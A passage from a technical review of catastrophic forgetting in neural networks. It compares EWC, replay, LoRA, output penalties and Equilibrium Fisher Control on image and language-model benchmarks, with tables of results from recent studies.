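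But probes can exaggerate how much a network remembers. A good probe score may reflect general features, such as edges and textures, that the network had before learning the task. In the ResNet-18 just described, a probe on the earliest block scored 64.5% before any forgetting, higher than one on the last block, so the stability of its score afterwards shows little about what the network had learned specifically for that task. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated a test that compares probes before and after a network learns a task. On split CIFAR-100, probe accuracy rose with training on the fifth task and soon dropped back to its earlier level once training moved on. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) also found that retraining the output layer recovers much of the lost accuracy but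 not all of it.

The findings are compatible if forgetting has more than one part. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, distinguish "shallow" forgetting, which a probe can recover, from "deep" forgetting, in which the features themselves are lost. They varied the amount of replay and found that a few stored examples were enough to preserve the features, but the output layer needed far more. This is because many different boundaries classify a few stored images perfectly, and most of those boundaries are wrong for the class as a whole. For language models, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) suggests a similar division between a loss of access that affects all old facts together and a slower erosion of individual facts.

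Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that the gap between deep and shallow forgetting was much smaller when each task had its own output head. This fits EWC's benchmark results with separate and shared heads. A more accurate penalty could slow the loss of features, but it could not repair a shared output layer as a probe does, because a probe learns class boundaries from old data.

### The collapse after a task switch

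Most experiments test a network only after it finishes training on a task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every training step and found that performance on old tasks often collapses just after training switches to a new task, then partly recovers. They named this the stability gap.

Accuracy on old tasks can fall much lower during training than it is at the end. One experiment used replay to train a network on miniImageNet, split into twenty class-incremental tasks. Final average accuracy was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy that each old task reached at any point averaged only 0.5%. The gap also grew as tasks became less alike. On three tasks of rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by 6.6 points, but the average lowest accuracy on old tasks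 fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

Part of the explanation is that a weight penalty has no effect until the weights have moved, so EWC's first step on a new task is the same as in plain training. In the earlier example, where A had curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and B had its minimum at $(0,0)$, the first step with a learning rate of 0.15 moves both weights from 1 to 0.85. This raises A's loss from 0 to 0.11. The penalty then pulls the first weight back, and training ends with a loss of 0.08 on A. De Lange and colleagues observed the gap with both EWC and Synaptic Intelligence (SI), even on split MNIST with a separate head for each task.

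Replay has a similar weakness. The network has already learned the stored examples, so their gradients are close to zero when the new task begins, and the new examples dominate the first few steps. The old examples regain influence only after the network has begun to get them wrong.

In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) tested whether a perfect objective would remove the stability gap by keeping all the old data and, at each new task, continuing to train the same network on everything seen so far. Accuracy on the first task still dropped sharply at every switch. A penalty that reproduced the old loss exactly would give the network the same objective, so better estimates of parameter importance cannot remove the gap by themselves. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same result in reinforcement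 learning, again with training on all tasks so far, even though the tasks differed only in how observations were encoded. Earlier work reviewed in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) had found the gap even when every task came from the same distribution.

A path with less forgetting probably exists. Hess and colleagues cite research showing that the loss on an old task often stays low along the straight line from that task's solution to a joint solution reached from it. Gradient descent does not follow that line, because it takes the step that lowers the total loss fastest. Hess and colleagues tried to guide it by applying the projection from Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) to a replay objective, but their preregistered experiments showed no clear and consistent benefit. When De Lange and colleagues tested GEM on its own on split MNIST, it had a larger stability gap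 than ordinary replay, even though it checks each step against the gradients on old tasks.

The gap matters in any system that must work while it learns, but it explains less about final accuracy, because a network with access to the old data can usually relearn what it lost. EWC relies only on its penalty, which may no longer resemble the old loss if training temporarily moves the network far from the old weights. Kao and colleagues' toy problem with two minima showed that this can make temporary forgetting permanent. It is unclear how often this happens in large networks.

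### When the old solution is the wrong target

All these experiments are based on the assumption that the network should preserve its old solutions, but in some applications, the purpose of learning from a sequence is to do well on something new. In *Affect and Effect*, Peire, Li and Schuller (2026) studied such a case, in which a network classifies emotions from electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity made at the scalp. These signals differ greatly between people, but a useful system must work for people whose data it was not trained on.

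They trained a small convolutional network on one person after another, treating each person as a task, and held out about a fifth of the people for testing. The DREAMER dataset has 23 people and four emotion classes, and the SEED dataset has 15 people and three. The table gives averages over several random seeds. The last column is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

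| Dataset | Method | Backward transfer | Final average accuracy | F1 on unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMER | Plain training | −0.52 | 29.7% | 0.22 |
| | EWC | −0.24 | 34.9% | 0.25 |
| | SI | −0.31 | 33.7% | 0.23 |
| | MAS | −0.40 | 33.2% | 0.23 |
| SEED | Plain training | −0.30 | 52.4% | 0.46 |
| | EWC | −0.14 | 52.2% | 0.44 |
| | SI | −0.19 | 50.9% | 0.43 |
| | MAS | −0.21 | 50.1% | 0.42 |

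All three penalties reduced forgetting, partly because the network learned less about each person. None produced a statistically significant improvement in forward transfer, the accuracy on people the network had not yet trained on. On DREAMER, every method's accuracy on unseen people was close to chance, so that dataset cannot show whether penalties hurt generalisation. On SEED, which is more informative, the penalties at most halved forgetting and did not improve results for new people.

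Peire and colleagues then examined possible reasons and found that noise distorted some importance estimates. When they reduced the batch size, SI's importance values grew almost in step with the variance of the gradients. But the empirical Fisher came close to the true one with about 500 samples, the number they used for EWC, so a shortage of samples does not explain EWC's result. Gradients for successive people continued to conflict on the weights that EWC marked as important. As importance accumulated, training on each new person also changed the network less.

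They also report that performance depended on the order in which the model was trained on different people's data. When they shuffled this order, the F1 score for one unseen person in SEED ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 with EWC and from 0.40 to 0.59 with plain training. The sensitivity to order was therefore already present without the penalties, which did not remove it.

Cleaner importance estimates might reduce the effect of noise, and a decay factor could keep the network flexible for longer, but neither would resolve the conflict between the penalty and the goal of finding features that work for everyone. The penalty ties the network to weights that suited the people whose data it has already been trained on, and the more accurately it does so, the less freedom the network has to find those features.

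## Results in pretrained and language models

When developers adapt a large language model to a new purpose, the old task is pretraining, in which the model learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. Even OLMo-2-1B, a fairly small model, trained on 4 trillion tokens. Developers seldom publish their pretraining text, so other people who fine-tune a model usually cannot replay it or use it to measure how much each weight matters to the old task.

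In language models, forgetting means losing general abilities, such as arithmetic, coding and following instructions. Researchers measure it as a rise in loss on held-out pretraining text or a fall in average benchmark scores. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate usually improves performance on the new task but does more damage to old abilities. Some researchers therefore repeat the fine-tuning with many settings and plot the best combinations of learning and forgetting, called the learning–forgetting frontier.

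EWC penalises changes to important weights, and it needs data to estimate which weights are important. When the pretraining corpus is unavailable, researchers can use public text instead, or measure importance only on tasks the model learned after pretraining. The experiments that gave EWC its best and worst results in 2026 differed in this choice, but also in other ways.

### Learning to translate

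In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) compared EWC with ten other ways to limit forgetting. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to translate from Amharic, Arabic or Spanish into English, using about a million sentence pairs. For EWC, they computed the empirical Fisher information on Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers.

Plain fine-tuning on Amharic raised translation quality from 45.6 to 71.5 on COMET, an automatic score, but lowered the average over eight general benchmarks from 44.9 to 38.6. EWC with a penalty strength of 100 reached 70.9 on translation and kept the general average at 42.4. Replay, which mixed Tülu 3 data into the training, reached 69.1 on translation and 40.7 on the general benchmarks. In all three languages, almost every setting of the other methods did worse on both measures than some setting of EWC. EWC-DR,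 a version with logit reversal that had done much better than EWC on image classes, scored 38.6 on the general benchmarks, the same as plain fine-tuning.

Another common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8, LoRA trains only 65,536 parameters for it. On Amharic, LoRA learned less than EWC and forgot more, scoring 67.2 on translation and 39.6 on the general benchmarks.

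Scholz and colleagues then fine-tuned the larger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish–English pairs in both directions. They also tested whether the model could still follow instructions about how to translate, such as to make a translation formal, change its grammatical gender or shorten it. All the fine-tuned models in the table scored 86.9 or 87.0 on COMET, up from 86.0.

| Training | General benchmarks | Instructions about translation |
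|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| EWC, strength 1,000 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| Replay of general instructions | 60.0 | 34.5 |
| Replay that includes translation instructions | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same, with those instructions worded differently | 60.9 | 33.7 |

With EWC, the model lost only 1.7 points on the general benchmarks, compared with 11.0 after plain fine-tuning. This is one of the strongest results for a weight penalty on a large model. But EWC hardly protected the model's ability to follow instructions about translation. When asked for a formal translation of a question about someone's favourite film, the original model used the formal Spanish "su película". After fine-tuning, with or without EWC, it used the informal "tu película".

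A poor choice of data for measuring importance does not seem to explain this. When Scholz and colleagues computed the Fisher information on translation instructions alone, the score for following them was still only 34.8, and the general average fell to 58.1. They suggest that translation training puts little pressure on the weights behind general abilities but sustained pressure on those that control translation, so a fixed penalty cannot hold the second group in place. They did not measure how far individual weights moved, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits EWC's earlier success on permuted MNIST and its failure on domain-incremental split MNIST.

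Replay preserved performance only on the instructions it included. Adding examples about grammatical gender raised accuracy on that instruction from 17.8% to 77.9%, but accuracy on formality was 53.7%, slightly below the 56.1% of plain fine-tuning. Most of the benefit also disappeared when the replayed instructions were worded differently from those in the test (last row of the table), because the model had partly memorised particular prompts.

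### A sequence of tasks without pretraining data

Wang and colleagues, whose method for selecting singular vectors was described earlier, tested EWC under harder conditions. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight tasks in turn, including finance, German text simplification and code completion, with 1,000 examples per task. They assumed no pretraining data was available. They ran the tasks in three orders, and the table shows one of these for Llama3-8B. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was not part of the training, so it measures how well the model kept an ability from pretraining.

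| Method | GSM8K | Average on the eight tasks | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.9% | 39.2 | −10.7 |
| EWC, strength 0.5 | 3.3% | 33.0 | −10.1 |
| Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) | 3.3% | 39.4 | −10.2 |
| Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning | 2.0% | 28.0 | −11.8 |
| Replay during training | 3.1% | 45.5 | −2.0 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 44.2% | 46.0 | −4.4 |
| Singular-vector selection | 51.6% | 49.6 | −0.9 |

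EWC had little effect here, but this is a weak test of its ability to protect what a model learned in pretraining. Its importance weights were calculated from earlier tasks in the sequence, so the penalty did not account for mathematics. The penalty strength was also fixed at 0.5, whereas the other 2026 experiments found good results with values from 100 to 10,000. However, strengths are hard to compare between studies because programs scale the Fisher information differently.

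Replay had the same gap because its memory contained only examples from the eight tasks. It greatly reduced forgetting of those tasks, but the model's mathematical ability still collapsed. Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning, a projection method that protects the directions with the largest singular values, did worst of all. Wang and colleagues had to change how the method measures each layer's importance, because the original procedure uses data from the preceding task, and this change may have worsened its results.

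LoRA's large advantage depends on which weights it adapts. In these experiments it changed only two of the matrices in each attention layer. Wang and colleagues extended two variants, PiSSA and MiLoRA, to all the linear layers. PiSSA trains the components with the largest singular values, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.4% to 3.6%. MiLoRA trains the components with the smallest, and its accuracy fell only from 45.5% to 41.6%. A low rank is therefore not enough to protect a model. The directions that training can change also matter, which is the premise of the projection methods.

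### Why some pretrained models forget more

How much a model forgets also depends on how it was pretrained. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same quadratic approximation as EWC, in which forgetting depends on how far the weights move and on the curvature in that direction. They tried to lower the curvature before fine-tuning, rather than restrict the movement as EWC does.

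One study used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) during pretraining. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. This favours weights where the loss stays low even if they change a little, but it roughly doubles the computation per step.

Watts and colleagues tested this on models with 60 million parameters, pretrained on 192 billion tokens. At the same fine-tuning loss, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 for models pretrained with the standard optimiser, AdamW, but by only 0.1 for models pretrained with SAM. They then added EWC, trying penalty strengths from 1,000 to 100,000, of which 10,000 worked best. With EWC, the SAM models still had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than the AdamW models on both code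 and music data, so the penalty did not make up for pretraining that left a model more prone to forgetting.

The benefit also appeared at a larger scale. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with SAM. Its average benchmark score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the standard recipe, but it forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. It did not forget less after fine-tuning on music data.

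In their measurements, the quadratic approximation used to derive EWC was accurate when the fine-tuning learning rate was small, but at higher rates it usually predicted more forgetting than occurred. Even a penalty that used the full Hessian would therefore tend to restrict large parameter changes too much.

In the newest of these studies, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that gives each weight matrix an update of equal size in all its singular directions. Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss, but once the models had trained on enough data, those pretrained with AdamW had the better frontier after fine-tuning. On a set of mathematics questions, this reversal came at 320 tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 for those with 600 million.

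Li and colleagues tested whether protecting against forgetting during fine-tuning would remove the reversal. On models with 60 million parameters, they tried EWC at four strengths from 1,000 to 40,000, and replay that replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the fine-tuning tokens with pretraining text. Their EWC formula halves the penalty, unlike that of Watts and colleagues, so a strength of 20,000 here corresponds to 10,000 in the earlier study. Both EWC and replay reduced forgetting, and on two of the four datasets they delayed the reversal from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter. AdamW still did better with large amounts of pretraining data, except on the mathematics questions at the largest budget, where Muon again did better when EWC was used.

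### Why penalties and replay treat facts differently

A theory of how language models store facts predicts that a penalty will slow forgetting but not prevent it. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) analysed a single-layer transformer in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. In their model, each token in a sentence supports each possible answer to some degree, and the network adds up this support, giving more weight to tokens that receive more attention.

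Suppose the Johns in the pretraining data studied mathematics and the Johns in the new data studied law. Training on the new data changes which subject the token "John" makes more likely in the model's predictions. If nothing protects what the model learned in pretraining, the token's effect eventually depends only on the new data.

With a penalty, the support settles between its old value and the value that fits the new data, as the weights did in the two-weight example. If the penalty's stiffness is a hundredth of the new loss's curvature, the support moves 99% of the way to its new value. Wang and colleagues argue that a token keeps its old knowledge only if all its associations have substantial importance, which is unlikely in a model that stores many facts. They conclude that penalties change how fast the model forgets but not where it ends up. This conclusion depends on the importances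 being low, because a stiffer penalty does change where the model ends up.

Replay changes the data that the model has to fit. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data is new, the target for each token becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{old answers}+\alpha\times\text{new answers}$$

With 10% replay, "John" supports mathematics with a weight of 0.1 instead of zero, and the surname can help identify which John the sentence is about.

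To test the theory, Wang and colleagues wrote biographies of 120,000 invented people and trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, first on five-sixths of the biographies and then on the rest. EWC slowed the early forgetting, but the model's final knowledge of the first group was no better than without it.

They also tested replay in which the original model generates the old examples. When half the training data was replay, accuracy on the first token of old facts was 55.9% if the prompts came from passages that received high attention, but only 19.0% if the prompts were random. With 10% replay, the figures were 22.0% and 11.0%. LoRA at rank 128 did not help, reaching 51.4% with the high-attention prompts and 50% replay. Replaying one biography of every person worked better than replaying two biographies of half the people.

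These results are compatible with EWC's success in the translation experiment because the tasks there interfere less with each other. The new biographies reuse the same names and sentence patterns for different facts, while translation relies little on the weights needed for general benchmarks. Slower forgetting may also be good enough when fine-tuning is short.

### Penalties on outputs

Another approach is to preserve what the model does and let the weights move freely. In *Learning without Forgetting* (2017), Li and Hoiem keep a frozen copy of the network from before the new task. They run the new task's inputs through this copy and train the network to match the copy's outputs while it also learns the new labels:

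$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{match}}$$

The matching term compares probabilities after dividing every score by a temperature $T$, which makes the less likely answers count for more. With scores of 4 and 0, the probability of the first answer is 0.98 at $T=1$ and 0.88 at $T=2$. The method needs no old data or importance values. Unlike diagonal penalties, it does not penalise changes to several weights that together leave the output unchanged.

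For language models, the usual version is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. If the fine-tuned model gives answer $y$ a probability of $p(y)$ and the original gives it $q(y)$, one form of the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

The main weakness of both methods is that they usually compare outputs only on the new task's inputs. In the Spanish experiment of Scholz and colleagues, a KL penalty with a strength of 0.05 kept the general average at 57.8, only two points above plain fine-tuning and well below EWC's 65.1. It did not help with translation instructions either. The penalty penalised changes on translation prompts, where the model had to change to learn, and did not directly constrain its answers to other questions.

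Learning without Forgetting had mixed results in the eight-task experiment. For Qwen3.5-9B in the first task order, it raised the final GSM8K score from 11.1% to 28.7% but lowered average performance on the eight tasks from 50.2 to 38.2. In the second order, it lowered the GSM8K score from 49.6% to 23.7%. The frozen copy of the model was taken after the preceding task, so it could pass on forgetting that had already occurred. Comparing outputs on a broad set of old inputs would address the method's main weakness but, like EWC, would require a stand-in for the old data.

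### Why on-policy training forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on fixed answers that someone else supplied. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that on-policy reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning when both reach similar performance on the new task.

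They explain this by how far the model moves from its original behaviour. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer half the time, one form of the correct answer 40% of the time and another form 10% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct forms in proportion, their probabilities become 80% and 20%, and the KL divergence from the original model is $\log 2\approx0.69$. If supervised training teaches only the rarer form, the model is also always right, but the divergence is $\log 10\approx2.30$.

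Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well. In a small image experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the correct answers were chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the choice of answers than from reinforcement learning itself.

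This is compatible with the weak results of the KL penalty in the translation experiment. There, the model had to learn fixed reference translations, and a small penalty could not replace them with answers closer to the model's own. Scholz and colleagues cite later comparisons, including one on translation, that also found less forgetting with on-policy training. But another study they cite found substantial forgetting when models learned a series of image-based reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning.

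### Has scale made interference a minor problem?

Andrew Lampinen, who works on AI and cognitive science, argues that scale and pretraining have reduced interference so much that the harder problem is now cumulative learning, in which new knowledge builds on old knowledge and makes later learning easier. If he is right, a method that only protects old weights addresses the easier part of continual learning.

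Unrelated updates should rarely interfere with each other in a large model, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, which is 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.001 with a million. Real gradients are not random, but *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) supports this prediction. Pretrained image models forgot less than models trained from scratch, and they forgot less as the model and the pretraining dataset grew. Some of the 2026 results are also consistent with it. When Scholz and colleagues trained the 1B model on other languages, its translation from German improved slightly.

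But researchers still measure too much forgetting to call interference a minor problem. The 8B translation model lost 11.0 points on general benchmarks while gaining one point of translation quality. The 1B model lost 7.0 points for the same language, though the training data also differed. In Wang and colleagues' eight-task experiment, plain fine-tuning reduced Qwen3.5-9B to 11.1% on GSM8K in the first task order, while singular-vector selection kept it at 72.3%.

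More pretraining does not always help either. Watts and colleagues found that models pretrained with AdamW became more sensitive to fine-tuning as pretraining continued on more tokens. The comparison with Muon shows that a model with a lower pretraining loss can forget more. Scale may reduce interference between unrelated tasks, but it does not reliably prevent forgetting when new training changes weights that old abilities depend on.

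The evidence gives more support to Lampinen's claim that cumulative learning is hard. Replayed examples about grammatical gender did not help the translation model with formality, and practice with one wording of an instruction did not carry over to another. The invented biographies showed the difficulty more clearly. When Pythia-160M saw only one biography of each person, it predicted the first token of a fact with 95.8% accuracy in the wording it had seen, but only 15.4% in a new wording. With five differently worded biographies per person, accuracy in new wordings rose to 94.7%. The model had stored the facts in both cases, but after seeing only one wording it could seldom use them in another context, and protecting its weights would only have preserved that limitation.

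## The argument for a better account of credit assignment

After covering Learning without Forgetting, EWC and Synaptic Intelligence (SI), McCaffary ends the review's discussion of regularisation by suggesting that "a deeper understanding of credit assignment within neural networks" would probably drive progress. McCaffary gives no argument for this.

More recent work puts the idea more strongly. *The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026) investigates whether forgetting follows from the way backpropagation assigns credit, which is to change every weight in proportion to a single loss. *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* (2026) tests a similar alternative but does not hold backpropagation solely responsible. As applied to weight penalties, the strongest argument I can construct for McCaffary's claim would run as follows:

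1. Backpropagation computes each weight's credit from the error on the current example, and during a new task every example comes from that task.
2. Part of the resulting update helps the new task and part harms old ones, but backpropagation delivers only the sum.
3. A weight penalty adds its own gradient to this sum afterwards. That gradient depends on the current weights and not on the current example.
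4. Such a correction cannot remove the harmful part of each update and keep the helpful part.
5. This is true however accurately the penalty measures importance.
6. Progress therefore needs a learning rule in which information about old tasks affects the credit itself, before the update exists.

If the argument is sound, there is a limit to what better importance estimates can achieve. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) formalises this argument and introduces a learning rule that meets the last requirement.

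### Learning and interference in one gradient

De Haan and colleagues consider class-incremental learning, where old and new classes share an output layer. The network gives each class $c$ a score $z_c$ and converts the scores to probabilities $p_c$. For a new image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the gradient of the usual loss is a sum over all classes, which splits into two parts:

$$\nabla L_B(x)=\underbrace{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{new}}(p_c-1_{c=y})\,\nabla z_c(x)}_{\text{learning term}}+\underbrace{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{old}}p_c\,\nabla z_c(x)}_{\text{interference term}}$$

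The symbol $1_{c=y}$ equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent subtracts both terms. Subtracting the interference term lowers the score of every old class, most of all for the classes to which the network assigns the highest probability.

Suppose a network has learned the digits 0 and 1 and now trains on 2 and 3. Each class has a bias, a weight that the network adds directly to that class's score, so the gradient for the bias is $p_c-1_{c=y}$.

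| New image | Probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 | Gradient for the old biases | Gradient for the new biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 | −0.6, 0.2 |
| A 3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2, −0.6 |

At any given weights, a penalty contributes the same vector for both images. A contribution of −0.2 to each old bias would cancel the average interference, but it would leave (0.1, −0.1) for the first image and (−0.1, 0.1) for the second. De Haan and colleagues prove more generally that if two new examples have different interference terms, no penalty that depends only on the weights can cancel both. They conclude that the remaining variation keeps suppressing the old outputs, even if the penalty contains perfect information about the old task's curvature.

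*Label Mapping Neural Networks with Response Consolidation for Class Incremental Learning* (2019) had already described this suppression, calling it "softmax suppression". *Putting a Face to Forgetting* derived the same effect and pointed out that it is strong only while the network confuses new examples with old classes, so it should fade as the network learns the new task. The suppression also matters when a network replays some old data. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) constructed three measures of gradient interference, one of them for interference from new classes in the last layer. Together, the three measures reliably predicted which old classes a network with replay would forget most.

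### How Equilibrium Fisher Control works

De Haan and colleagues' method, Equilibrium Fisher Control (EFC), stores the old weights and the diagonal Fisher information, as EWC does. EWC uses them to change the loss, whereas EFC uses them to change the neurons' activity while the network processes each example.

It begins by computing a preservation signal for every neuron. For neuron $k$, with inputs $r_j$ and incoming weights $\theta_{jk}$, the signal is

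$$\gamma_k=-\beta\sum_j r_j\,F_{jk}\,(\theta_{jk}-\theta_{jk}^*)$$

Here $F_{jk}$ is the weight's Fisher value, $\theta_{jk}^*$ is its old value, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The paper prints this formula with a plus sign in some places and a minus sign in others, but only the minus sign pulls a neuron back towards its old behaviour. Suppose two incoming weights have Fisher values of 2 and 5 and have risen 0.1 and 0.3 above their old values. If only the first input is active, with an activity of 1, and $\beta=1$, the signal is −0.2. The second weight has moved further and has the higher Fisher value, but it contributes nothing because its input is inactive for the current image. EWC would pull both weights back on every image.

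The learning signal comes from a feedback controller, which compares the network's output with a target and accumulates the error over time:

$$\dot u=-(r_{\text{output}}-r_{\text{target}})-\alpha u,\qquad \psi_i=Q_i\,u$$

The controller's state is $u$, the leak $\alpha$ keeps it from growing too large, and the matrix $Q_i$ converts it into a signal $\psi_i$ for each neuron in layer $i$. A network could learn these matrices, but de Haan and colleagues calculated them from the derivatives of the output with respect to each layer's activity. Backpropagation uses the same derivatives, so EFC differs from it more in how the network uses this information than in where the information comes from.

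Both signals then act on the neurons together:

$$\tau\,\dot r_i=-r_i+e^{\psi_i+\gamma_i}\odot\sigma(W_i\,r_{i-1})$$

The last factor, $\sigma(W_i r_{i-1})$, is the layer's ordinary activity, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\tau$ sets the speed. The program runs these equations until nothing changes. Each neuron's activity then equals its ordinary activity multiplied by $e^{\psi+\gamma}$. If a neuron's ordinary activity is 2, its learning signal is 0.5 and its preservation signal is −0.2, it settles at $2e^{0.3}\approx2.70$. Without preservation it would have reached 3.30. The output still has to reach its target, so the controller must either give this neuron a larger learning signal or get more of the change from neurons with less protection. In the ideal version of the method, the controller finds the smallest total learning signal that corrects the output.

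The weights change only after the network has settled:

$$\Delta W_i=\left(r_i-\sigma(W_i\,r_{i-1})\right)r_{i-1}^\top$$

In the example, the difference in brackets is 0.70 instead of 1.30, so the active weight changes by little more than half as much. A weight whose input is silent does not change. After many such updates, the network produces the corrected activity with less help from the controller.

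De Haan and colleagues argue that the interactions between neurons recover information that the diagonal Fisher leaves out. Their main theoretical result is that the change in the weights is approximately

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\eta\,\tilde F_A^{-1}\,\nabla L_B$$

where $\tilde F_A$ approximates the full Fisher matrix for the old task. This looks like the rule used by natural continual learning (NCL), which applies such a matrix to ordinary backpropagated gradients.

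The proof describes only where training converges, not individual updates, because it sets the learning signal to zero and solves for the total distance from the old weights. Training with a penalty that uses the full Fisher matrix also converges to a point that satisfies an equation of the same form. At the start of a new task, no weight has moved yet, so EFC has no preservation signal and, like EWC, cannot filter the first update.

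Their bound on forgetting when the task is known also does not establish an advantage over EWC, because it divides the squared length of the new gradient by the largest eigenvalue of $\tilde F_A$, when the inequality requires the smallest. In the earlier example, where task A had curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and task B's gradient was $(1,1)$, the actual rise in A's loss would be about 50 times their bound. The case for EFC therefore depends on its experiments.

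### A penalty with the full Fisher matrix

The most informative experiment gave EWC the full Fisher matrix, which it normally lacks. De Haan and colleagues could compute this matrix because their network was small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained it on two class-incremental MNIST tasks and compared plain backpropagation, ordinary EWC, EWC with the full matrix, and EFC. All four methods started from the same solution to the first task, and the researchers adjusted training so that each reached 90% accuracy on the second task after the same number of steps.

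De Haan and colleagues first measured how closely the simpler matrices resembled the full one, on a scale where 1 means identical apart from size. The diagonal Fisher scored about 0.09, and the identity matrix, which treats all weights alike, about 0.01. Plain backpropagation increased the first task's loss most, and EWC increased it less. The full matrix and EFC gave similar increases in loss, although accuracy on the first task fell less with EFC. They suspect that the stored matrix became inaccurate as the weights moved.

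The methods differed more clearly in their combined loss on both tasks, with all the classes competing. This loss fell and then rose with every version of backpropagation, including the one with the full Fisher matrix, but converged with EFC. Missing interactions between weights therefore cannot be the only reason that EWC fails in this setting.

However, a penalty based on the full Fisher matrix can still greatly underestimate the damage to old tasks, because the matrix describes the old loss only near the old weights. Suppose the network gives an image from an old task a score of 5 for its correct class and 0 for a new class. The new class then has a probability of about 0.007, so the loss is nearly flat with respect to that class's bias. If later training raises the bias by 10, the image's loss rises by 5.0, but the Fisher approximation predicts a rise of only 0.33. Information about interactions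 between weights could not correct this error, because the example has only one weight.

This makes it hard to attribute the full matrix's failure to how backpropagation assigns credit. The penalty might instead have failed because it was the wrong size for large changes.

### Accuracy on the standard benchmarks

De Haan and colleagues then tested EFC on longer sequences. For MNIST, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, they used a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 and trained one hidden layer and an output layer on top. They tuned the settings for each method and trained it for 20 passes through each task's data. The table gives class-incremental accuracy, averaged over five random seeds. The replay method, DER++, stored 200 examples.

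| Method | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 19.3% | 19.6% | 3.8% |
| EWC | 19.8% | 20.9% | 4.6% |
| Online EWC | 20.2% | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| SI | 19.7% | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| EFC | 51.4% | 50.2% | 8.8% |
| Replay, 200 examples | 71.1% | 62.3% | 10.5% |
| Joint training | 98.2% | 92.2% | 60.0% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, EFC closed about 40% of the gap between plain and joint training, while EWC closed almost none of it. EFC's accuracy varied considerably between seeds, with standard deviations of 4.8 and 7.0 points. Since both methods store the same information about old tasks, the difference between their results is the paper's best evidence that how a network uses that information matters.

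On Tiny ImageNet, EFC closed only 9% of the gap. It came close to replay there, but replay had only 200 examples, one for each class. When the network was given the task identity, EFC had little or no advantage over online EWC. It led by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on Tiny ImageNet, but on MNIST it scored 98.3%, below online EWC's 99.2%.

The two methods also led to different kinds of errors on MNIST. With online EWC, the network assigned nearly every image to the last pair of digits, whereas with EFC it confused old and new digits in both directions. So EFC reduced the bias towards recent classes, but the network still could not separate digits from different tasks well.

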